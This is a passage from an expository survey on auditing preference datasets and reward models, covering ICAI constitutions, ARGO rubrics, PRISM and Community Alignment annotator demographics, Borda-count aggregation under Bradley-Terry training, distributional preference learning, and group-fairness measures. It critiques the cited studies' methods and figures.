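The PRISM test was meant to explain differences between groups. People born in one region had ranked Mistral-7B unusually high, and people born in another had ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. From 30 pairs in which the first group chose Mistral, ICAI inferred a preference for concise responses. From 80 pairs in which the second group rejected Llama, it often inferred a preference for more detailed descriptions.

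The way the researchers selected these pairs makes the explanations hard to trust. Mistral's response won every pair in the first set, so a rule favouring any trait that distinguishes Mistral's responses from its rivals' would reproduce the labels, whether or not the group cared about that trait. To check, an auditor could run the same analysis on pairs in which people from other regions chose Mistral. If "concise" ranked first again, it would be a description of Mistral's responses rather than of the group's preferences.

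### Measuring how much a rule explains

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents an open-source toolkit, built on ICAI, for measuring which traits a preference dataset encourages and how models differ in them. The Feedback Forensics app reports the relevance of each rule, which is the share of pairs to which an LLM judge thinks it applies, and its accuracy, which is the share of those pairs in which it picks the response the annotator chose. Two further measures follow from these:

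kappa = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

strength = kappa × relevance

Both range from −1 to 1. A kappa of 0 means that the rule predicts no better than a coin toss, and a negative value means that annotators tended to choose the opposite of what the rule predicts.

Suppose the rule "choose the response with both sides" applies to 400 of 1,000 pairs and correctly predicts the preferred response in 300 of them. Its relevance is 0.4 and its accuracy 0.75, so its kappa is 0.5 and its strength 0.2. Subtracting the 100 wrong predictions from the 300 right ones and dividing by 1,000 also gives 0.2, so strength ranks rules in the same order as ICAI's last step. A rule favouring longer responses that applies to all 1,000 pairs and is right in 600 has a strength of 0.2 too. An auditor should report relevance and accuracy alongside strength, because strength alone doesn't distinguish a firm preference on some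 questions from a slight one on all of them.

Findeis and colleagues used relevance and accuracy to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, selected by hand the ones that looked problematic, and had GPT-4o mini test those on about 13,000 pairs. The table gives some of their figures for LMArena and PRISM, and the strength calculated from them.

| "Select the response that…" | LMArena: accuracy | Relevance | Strength | PRISM: accuracy | Relevance | Strength |
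|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% | 97.1% | 0.14 | 57.7% | 96.9% | 0.15 |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 0.11 | 71.6% | 17.7% | 0.08 |
| feels more casual and friendly | 43.3% | 61.2% | −0.08 | 41.1% | 74.5% | −0.13 |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 9.6% | −0.04 | 26.1% | 23.1% | −0.11 |
| puts neutrality above information | 40.8% | 10.2% | −0.02 | 58.0% | 46.2% | 0.07 |

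The LMArena result for casual responses appears to contradict Movva and colleagues, who found that LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone. Length may explain part of the difference, because casual answers are probably shorter on average, and Movva and colleagues control for word count, while accuracy and strength are not adjusted for it. The two analyses also used different samples and different descriptions of the tone.

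Findeis and colleagues also report a preference for assertive answers and say it is notably common in political contexts. Their figures don't support the claim about political contexts. A rule in favour of responses that lack neutrality on political matters was right 49.6% of the time on LMArena and 38.9% on PRISM. It did better than chance only on AlpacaEval, at 55.6%, where it applied to about nine pairs.

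### How a list of rules becomes a verdict

A list of rules doesn't determine which response to prefer when the rules conflict. For the abortion question, one rule might favour giving both sides, another stating the law correctly and a third being brief. If response A satisfies only the first rule and response B only the other two, a majority vote picks B. A procedure that follows the most accurate applicable rule might pick A. An LLM judge given all three rules could choose either, and a reader couldn't tell why from the list.

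*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same written rules, an LLM judge and a majority vote, using six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and LMArena data. The two methods chose the same response in only 73.4% of test pairs. The judge reproduced 64.5% of the human labels and the majority vote 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues argue that some of the judge's accuracy comes from its own preferences, which it uses where the rules don't settle the choice.

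Models also apply the same rule differently. When two models both considered a rule relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. A model that applied the same rules twice reached the same judgement 80.5% of the time. Differences between models account for about 8 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, and inconsistency within a model could account for the rest. An auditor can reduce that inconsistency by repeating each judgement, but still needs to name the model that applied the rules.

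Poor candidate rules make these problems worse. In one of Clifford and colleagues' runs on AlpacaEval, the 30 selected rules had an average accuracy of 88% on the pairs used to choose them and 59% on new pairs. Half of the rules applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) also found that many of ICAI's candidates were tailored to the pair they came from. Its method keeps the candidate closest to the centre of each group instead of a random one, so that an odd rule is less likely to represent the whole group.

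Clifford and colleagues drop weak candidate rules early. A language model rewrites each borderline rule after reading pairs on which it succeeds and pairs on which it fails. Many of the resulting rules include exceptions, such as preferring specific details unless the prompt asks for brevity. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%. The vote reproduced 64.6% of the human labels, compared with 65.5% for the judge. An auditor who uses a majority vote with these rules therefore loses little accuracy and can trace each verdict to the rules that produced it.

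In ICAI, a language model explains each choice in a single pass. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) instead has several model-played personas debate the comparison and offer competing reasons, then derives its principles from those reasons. Either an LLM judge or a decision tree applies the principles. A tree has the advantage that anyone can see which principle it checks first.

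On two benchmarks of creative preferences, Democratic ICAI predicted choices better on average than earlier methods based on principles, and language models preferred its constitutions. Its debate may well produce reasons that a single explanation would miss, which matters because people can like a poem or story for many reasons. But these reasons are still a model's guesses about what the annotators thought, and the language models' preference for its constitutions doesn't establish that people would prefer them too.

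### Writing a rubric for a reward model

Sodhi and colleagues explain a reward model instead of a dataset. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), looks for the rubric with which an LLM judge best reproduces the reward model's preferences. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it tries to find the rubric that minimises the average of

KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) )

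The first term is the reward model's probability that y₁ is better, and the second is the judge's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second is from the first, and is 0 when they are equal. If the reward model prefers response A with a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.002 for a rubric that leads the judge to 70%, 0.22 for one that leads it to 40%, and 0.67 for one that leads it to 99%, even though at 99% the judge favours the same response as the reward model. ARGO therefore looks for rubrics that reproduce the reward model's uncertainty as well as its choices.

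The search uses reinforcement learning, with a policy that writes rubrics instead of answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme.
2. An LLM judge, which stays the same throughout, applies each rubric to the training pairs. The rubric's score is the judge's agreement with the reward model.
3. Training makes high-scoring rubrics more likely.
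4. The system rewrites the policy's prompt to include what worked and what failed.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to the two reward models mentioned earlier, one for ordinary users and one for experts on OpenAI's policies. The ordinary-user rubric lists relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code or names second, and accuracy only fourth. According to this rubric, the reward model tolerates minor inaccuracies and may penalise a refusal to guess. The expert rubric's first criterion is delivering exactly what the user asked for and as little else as possible, and its second is factual accuracy. It penalises lists of optional extras and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email, and it favours refusals of fewer than 60 words.

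Part of this contrast may arise because the two groups judged different prompts and responses. A rubric also describes a whole domain. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that one rubric may be too coarse when what makes a good answer varies within the domain, as it does between sales reports and legal documents, and suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt.

The expert rubrics changed during training. Early ones had strict limits, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with harmful instructions. Later ones used percentage weights, including 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. The last and most accurate rubrics dropped most of the limits and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. ARGO's search for agreement thus favoured rubrics that leave more of the value judgement unwritten. This makes auditing harder, because a reader who might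 object to a 5% weight for safety can't tell from the rubric how much weight the judge gives it.

For the ordinary-user population, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original labels. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which makes the pattern easier to put into words. That is plausible, but elsewhere in their post accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same here, the comparison favours the rubrics trained on that model's labels. Either way, the better rubrics fail to reproduce about a quarter of the choices, and an auditor should read some of those pairs before treating the rubric as a full description.

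ARGO also produced a rubric for the reward model that had preferred a better-looking web page with broken buttons. The rubric gave the most weight to the quality of the content, the layout and the typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. It described the model correctly, but the model had been trained on appearance alone. Sodhi and colleagues suggest fixing this by adding a separate reward for functionality.

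### Whether the rule is the reason

A rule can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from the preference dataset HelpSteer2, in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one, which names the two words it can't interpret, so a model might infer a rule in favour of detail. But the annotator's written explanation was about tone. The other response asked the user to rephrase the message in English, which the annotator found dismissive.

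A constitution's accuracy on a whole dataset also doesn't show why annotators preferred the responses they did. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each derive a constitution from the same PRISM data. An LLM judge reproduced 65.7% of the test labels using DeepSeek's list and 66.0% using GPT-4o mini's. DeepSeek's rules favoured responses that showed understanding of the user's concern or considered personal relationships, while GPT-4o mini's favoured responses that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice about cash flow. A reader who had only one of the lists could easily mistake it for an account of what PRISM's annotators value.

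Several of these rules are also too narrow to have contributed much to the predictions. Few conversations in PRISM can have depended on cash flow or on "more detailed cleaning steps", another of GPT-4o mini's rules, so the judge probably labelled many pairs without relying on the list. An auditor can check this by having the same judge label the pairs with no rules, and again with a list derived from an unrelated dataset. If the accuracy hardly changes, it is weak evidence about the rules.

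Findeis and colleagues make no causal claim for their constitutions. Like Movva and colleagues, they treat a correlation as enough reason to warn about what a reward model might learn. But ICAI may miss harmful patterns, so a dataset can contain them even if its constitution has no objectionable rules.

Asking annotators for their reasons gives better evidence. Bell and colleagues derive principles from the explanations that HelpSteer2's annotators wrote, and add general principles from what PRISM's participants, before using the models, said they wanted from AI. Survey respondents preferred the resulting constitution to one from ICAI. The comparison doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed, because the general principles changed too. People can also invent a respectable reason after making a choice, so an explanation that doesn't fit the annotator's other choices deserves some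 suspicion.

Developers would also like to edit the rules, for example by deleting the tolerance for minor inaccuracies, and then train a model on the corrected rubric. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such an edit would change the trained model as intended. One difficulty is that criteria overlap. Even without the clause about inaccuracies, the ordinary-user rubric would still favour a confident tone and concrete answers, and a policy could satisfy both by making things up. Sodhi and colleagues propose training policies against edited rubrics and measuring both the targeted behaviour and any new faults.

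Bell and colleagues ran a broader version of this test by training models on the two constitutions. The models performed similarly on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on their constitution emphasised ethics, safety and non-discrimination much more. Replacing a whole constitution can therefore change how a model answers, but this doesn't show that deleting a single rule would remove the behaviour it describes.

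## Finding whose preferences are counted

A rule that reproduces most of a dataset's labels describes the annotators' collective choices, but not who they were or whether other people would have chosen differently. If the labels favour a balanced answer about abortion, nearly all the annotators may want balance, or most may want an answer that takes their side and accept balance as second best. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know who the annotators were and how training combined their choices.

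### Who labelled the main open datasets

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
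| Records show who gave each label | no | yes | yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

HH-RLHF's 115 annotators made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average. The released data do not link labels to individual annotators, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a few of them made most of the comparisons, or whether religious and non-religious annotators chose differently.

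The instructions also varied. HH-RLHF's annotators judged helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other, while PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, so as to collect their own views. A refusal that wins in HH-RLHF may therefore have won because the annotator was following an instruction, whereas one that wins in PRISM reflects only the participant's opinion of it.

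Disagreement between annotators is the least documented part of preference data. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, but HH-RLHF and PRISM have no comparable figure because only one person annotated each prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset, apart from one devoted to safety, in which several people labelled the same prompts. The AlpacaEval set has four labels per pair, but Community Alignment has far more prompts and records who the annotators were.

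### PRISM and the choice of who decides

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to connect each rating to the person who gave it. In late 2023 they recruited English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including a sample of about 300 people in each of the UK and the US, matched to census data. Participants completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

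The sample is broad but still mostly Western. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists 892 White participants (64%) among the 1,396 whose conversations are in the data. It lists only five Hindus and three Sikhs.

People from different groups raised different subjects. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. A difference between two groups' ratings may therefore reflect what they asked about rather than what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues checked this by finding clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People still disagreed within such clusters about which answers were better.

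The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa and Llama-7B fell seven places among those in Asia. Rankings also varied between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who lets a small panel choose one model for everyone. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched samples, and panels of 100 people who were all male, all White or all aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model its members rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how much the wider population liked that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US, all-male panels did worse for the population as a whole than mixed ones. All-White panels did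 slightly better for the population on average but worse for non-White participants.

No model satisfied most Americans in the sample. The most popular one came first in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that a single model should not be expected to satisfy everyone, but the figure doesn't mean that most people preferred any one other model. With four answers to choose from, a model would come first 25% of the time by chance, and one that comes first 45% of the time could still beat every other model in two-way comparisons.

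### Community Alignment and the missing candidates

Before collecting their dataset, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses to each. One was balanced, two expressed opposite values, and one was a Llama model's default answer. For a user struggling with a loss, for example, one response might appeal to faith and another to the time healing takes.

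Most of the prompts tested two dimensions on which people's values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension and averaged the scores for each person. In every country, people's averages centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell towards the secular and self-expression ends of the two dimensions.

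According to the paper, the models' responses match only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models, so a single unusual model could change it considerably. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama response, which may make people appear further from the models than they are. The finding that people's preferences vary while the models respond similarly doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

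This similarity limits what annotators can express. When the researchers drew four responses independently from one model, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. Prompting the model for "diverse values", as was done for Community Alignment, raised the figure to 60%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

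To test whether this mattered for training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label the responses as a person with a given value would. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses barely moved towards that value. Models fine-tuned on the more varied responses beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the responses and judged the comparisons, so the experiment shows that varied responses make a preference learnable, but it does not measure how many people hold that preference.

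In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default response. They also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. If 12 people labelled the same abortion prompt and split 7–5 between two responses, an auditor can check whether the split follows country, age or gender. The annotators were paid workers, and only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so a 7–5 split is not an estimate of national opinion.

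### What one score does with disagreement

A standard reward model has no input for the annotator's identity, so it gives a response the same score whoever is reading it. Training therefore has to combine conflicting preferences into one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how training does this. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received.

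Suppose annotators rank three responses to "Is abortion wrong?". Response A defends a right to abortion, B gives the arguments on both sides, and C declines to discuss the question. 60% of the annotators rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response beats each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (defends the right) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
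| B (both sides) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (declines) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A wins both its contests by 60 to 40, but B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. Adding up wins in this way is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, so B gets the highest score.

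The reason lies in the penalty that training minimises. At its lowest point, the win rates that the model predicts for a response add up to the response's actual total. For response a, summing over every other response b,

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

The left side is larger for a response with a higher score, so a response with a larger total on the right must have a higher score. In this example, with C's score fixed at 0, the solution is about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the ideal policy from the first section, with β at 0.1, would write B about 21 times as often as A.

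The proof assumes that the dataset contains unlimited labels, that every pair of responses is equally common and that the scores can take any values. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, and a neural network's score for one response affects its scores for similar ones. The theorem is still a useful guide to how training tends to change the scores. In a simulation with a hidden variable that affected only some options, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average benefit to people.

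### For and against the balanced answer

Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. If a developer has to give everyone the same answer, there is a good case for choosing one that everyone can accept. Borda counting also works well when annotators disagree only because of noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if random variation in people's judgements is the same for every response, the learned order will usually match the order of average benefit.

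Most annotators prefer A to B, and if the dataset contained only comparisons between these two, A would score about 0.41 higher. Adding C, which every annotator considers worse than B, puts B ahead of A. Whoever generates the candidate responses can therefore decide the outcome without changing any annotator's opinion.

The rule also rewards dishonest labelling. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, wins. They would need to know roughly how the others vote and to act together, which is unlikely among contractors who never meet. An organised group could do this more easily on a public voting site.

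Neither side can appeal to how strongly people feel, because comparisons don't record it. Imagine that people could rate the benefit of each response from 0 to 10:

| | 60% of annotators | 40% of annotators | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of A barely prefer it to B | A 10, B 9, C 0 | B 10, C 9, A 0 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Supporters of A strongly prefer it to B | A 10, B 1, C 0 | B 10, C 9, A 8 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

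Both populations give the same labels, so no training method could tell from the comparisons alone whether A or B benefits people more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They give the example of an imaginary chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying. Training on the applicants' choices would teach the chatbot to leave out this information, which matters a great deal to the poorer minority. But the researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences determine the result.

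PRISM's sliders were partly meant to record strength of feeling, but people may use the same scale differently. Li and colleagues report an average rating of 71 in Africa and 61 in the Middle East. African participants may have liked the answers more, or they may simply have used the upper part of the scale. Li and colleagues also find that Black participants attach more importance to creativity, diversity and personalisation. They offer a cultural explanation, but this difference too may only reflect how participants used the scale.

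Choosing between A and B is a value judgement about how to treat a divided public. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's labels has made that judgement, usually without writing it down. An auditor can reveal it by finding prompts that several annotators labelled and comparing the majority's choice with the response the reward model scores highest.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

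Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In its simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ is a sign that people judge the response by different standards. More data will not necessarily reduce it, because it represents differences among people's judgements and not the model's lack of evidence.

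For a whole dataset, the method calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, whose two parts had different instructions, without telling the model about the difference. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness part, 0.77 for the harmlessness part and 0.53 for the two combined. An auditor could use a drop like this to detect that a developer has mixed incompatible data.

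They also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A more flexible distributional model did worse, at 32.1%, when they used its average score. When they ranked responses by the bottom 1% of each response's range of scores, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was then 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

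Ranking by the bottom of the range is cautious, which has a political effect on contested questions. If the defence of abortion rights and the balanced answer have the same mean, but people differ more over the first, the balanced answer ranks higher. A developer may want that, but it penalises any view that a minority strongly dislikes. The method also can't identify who disagrees or why. A wide range could reflect religious differences, conflicting instructions or careless labelling, and an auditor needs annotator records to tell which.

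### Comparing reward models with survey respondents

Many reward models come without annotator records. An auditor can still compare their scores with the opinions of known groups, as Elle did with seven open reward models. She used OpinionQA and PRISM for opinions, and two datasets of stereotypes. OpinionQA has 493 questions and 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and political party.

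Elle turned each model's scores into shares using softmax, the exponential formula described earlier. Elle then measured the distance between these shares and a group's actual answers, divided it by the largest possible distance, and subtracted the result from 1. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for one based on Pythia 7B. The choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of group did, but the order of the groups was similar from model to model. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizens compared with non-citizens. The models aligned best with people from the American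 South and people with less formal education.

The absolute figures are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the scores. The table applies the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Elle used for PRISM, to four invented reward models on a yes-or-no question to which 60% of a group answer yes.

| Score for "yes" minus score for "no" | Share for "yes" | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|
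| 0.4 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.57 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.91 |
| −0.2 | 45% | 0.87 |

The second row shows the first row's model with every score multiplied by ten. Both versions score the group's preferred answer higher, but the second has far lower alignment. A model that has learned nothing and scores both answers equally gets 0.91, and even one that scores the less popular answer slightly higher does better than the second. Beaver's scores may therefore reflect less typical opinions than the Pythia model's, or they may just be more widely spread.

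If both models are well calibrated, the size of the gap between scores is meaningful, and a gap of 4 predicts that 98% of people will choose "yes". But developers train reward models on different data and with different methods, so their scores may be on different scales. An auditor could rescale each model's scores to fit the same set of human choices before comparing them.

Similar rankings of groups are better evidence, but the scale may affect those too. A model that scores every answer nearly equally will appear closest to groups whose members are evenly divided and furthest from groups whose members mostly agree. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order without sharing any opinions. Elle found low alignment for people at the political extremes, who may well answer more uniformly than others. To check for this effect, an auditor could add an artificial model that scores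 all answers equally and compare its ranking of groups with those of the real models.

Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a group to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female". This had little effect, and most models matched a group's answers better without the description. So a developer can't rely on a prompt to make these models represent a group they serve badly.

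All seven models date from around 2023, and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Three of the models come from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, and one of those has only a billion parameters. None is one of the newer generative reward models that NVIDIA and DeepSeek now describe. The method is still useful, but the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

### Agreement with groups and rewards for their views

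Li and colleagues tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They grouped PRISM's participants by nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. They then calculated how often a reward model and a participant preferred the same response in a pair, instead of turning scores into opinion shares. This avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which response scores higher.

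Their measure of unfairness is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates. Across the nine models, it was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion.

The gap for religion is the largest but also the least reliable. It compares the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, and some religious groups in PRISM have only a handful of members. If a reward model's true agreement rate with everyone were 65%, a group with 100 comparisons could easily appear 9 points above or below that by chance. The researchers' chi-squared tests found most of the religious gaps significant, but these tests treat every comparison as independent, and PRISM's participants typically made 19 each. Groups also asked about different things, and a model may agree less with people who asked harder questions. An auditor could reduce these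 problems by leaving out the smallest groups, resampling whole participants instead of single comparisons, and comparing groups on similar prompts.

Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, though they caution that the models' training data differ. Their figures offer little support for a link between size and fairness. The only 27-billion-parameter model has the widest gap for religion, and its average gap over the nine attributes is 5.0 points, compared with 4.4 for one of the 7-billion-parameter models.

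The other disparity they measured was in the rewards given to different groups' views. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions, including "Should we ban abortions?", from the perspective of a member of a particular group. Reward models then scored the answers. In the results they highlight, answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −6.94 for a Christian, −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Non-binary perspectives scored lower than male and female ones.

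A language model wrote these answers, not Buddhist or non-binary people. The scores therefore show how reward models rate the language model's imitation of a Buddhist, which may be a caricature or may mention religion where the question didn't call for it. To find out whether real Buddhists' views score poorly, an auditor would need answers that Buddhists had written or approved.

Li and colleagues tried to confirm the regional pattern with CIVICS, a dataset of public statements on subjects such as disability rights. European statements again scored well, but Canadian ones scored second lowest of seven countries, even though North American perspectives had been near the top in the main test. The statements also came from different organisations and said different things, so the differences in score can't be attributed to country alone.

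### A repair that equalises scores

To reduce these disparities, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models with a method they call Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It uses pairs of answers to the same question, written from the perspectives of different groups, and minimises

(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first part pushes the two answers towards equal scores. The second penalises changes from the model's original weights θ₀, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

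| | Gemma 2B, before | After | Llama 3.2 3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Mean squared difference in reward | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Benchmark accuracy, chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Benchmark accuracy, safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Benchmark accuracy, reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

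Shrinking all of the Gemma model's scores to 38% of their size would produce the same large fall in squared differences without changing any preference. The agreement gap is better evidence because shrinking the scores doesn't affect it. It fell by more than 40% in both models, but the researchers chose the value of λ that did best on the test data, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

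The gap in agreement between groups can shrink without the neglected groups being better off. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the models had served badly and sometimes fell for those they had served well. Either change narrows the gap, so an auditor should ask for each group's agreement rate before and after the repair.

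FaRM also assumes that the perspectives of different groups deserve equal scores on every question. Many people would accept this as neutral for "Should we ban abortions?" Equal scores are harder to defend when one answer contains a factual error, because the training would teach the reward model to ignore the error. Using FaRM only on questions without a factual answer would avoid some of this damage, but someone would have to decide which questions those are.

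## Testing a reward model with chosen inputs

Li and colleagues' answers from a Buddhist's or a Christian's perspective differed in many ways at once, so nobody could tell which difference had changed the score. An auditor who can query a reward model can avoid this problem by choosing the inputs. There are two ways to do this, and both need only the model's scores. The auditor can score every possible one-word answer to a question, so that the result doesn't depend on which answers the auditor thought of, or compare two responses that differ in only one respect.

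### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so an auditor can score and rank every possible one-token answer to a question. Ranking every two-token answer would take about 16 billion scores with Llama 3's vocabulary. Christian and colleagues (2025) therefore asked a question that one token can answer: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The exhaustive token search covered ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six were based on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters.

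The table compares two of the models, both from the same developer.

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "hope" | "freedom", "love", "life", "connection", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest | "Hitler", "murderers", words for rape, slurs, "blacks" | fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

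A complete ranking reveals words that an auditor would not have thought to test. The high end of the Llama-based model's ranking included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. "Homosexuals" came second to last, above only a fragment of code.

Christian and colleagues attribute the bottom of the first list to training against harmful answers. They attribute the bottom of the second to training for helpfulness, since a scrap of code is a useless answer. Both explanations are plausible, but the rankings can't confirm them, because the two models also started from different language models.

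### Asking for the worst thing

The scores reflect whether a word is an acceptable thing to say as well as whether it names something good. If they measured only how good each thing is, asking for the worst thing ever would have roughly reversed the order. Instead, many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

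A reward model may score a word low because it rates what the word refers to low, or because it penalises the word in any answer. An auditor can separate the two by scoring the word as both the best thing and the worst thing, then subtracting and adding the scores. Suppose "freedom" scores 3 as the best thing and −5 as the worst, while a slur scores −9 on both. The differences are 8 and 0, and the sums are −2 and −18. This shows that the slur ranks low because the model penalises the word in any answer, not because it rates the people the word refers to low.

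Nine of the ten models showed the framing effect described earlier for the best thing, distinguishing more finely among positive words, but only five showed it for the worst thing, distinguishing more finely among negative words. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators normally choose the better response and never the worse one, which could leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers. One-word answers are weak evidence for this, but a developer could test it by asking some annotators to pick the worse response.

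### Words for social groups

Several of the models rank words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear mostly in the rejected responses of preference data, for example in insults, so a model learns to give the word itself a low score. Hate-speech detectors have made the same mistake with words such as "Muslim".

To find out whether people would rank such words differently, the researchers used Eloeverything, a website where volunteers see two items from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose the one they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users. The reward models scored the site's roughly 7,500 items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

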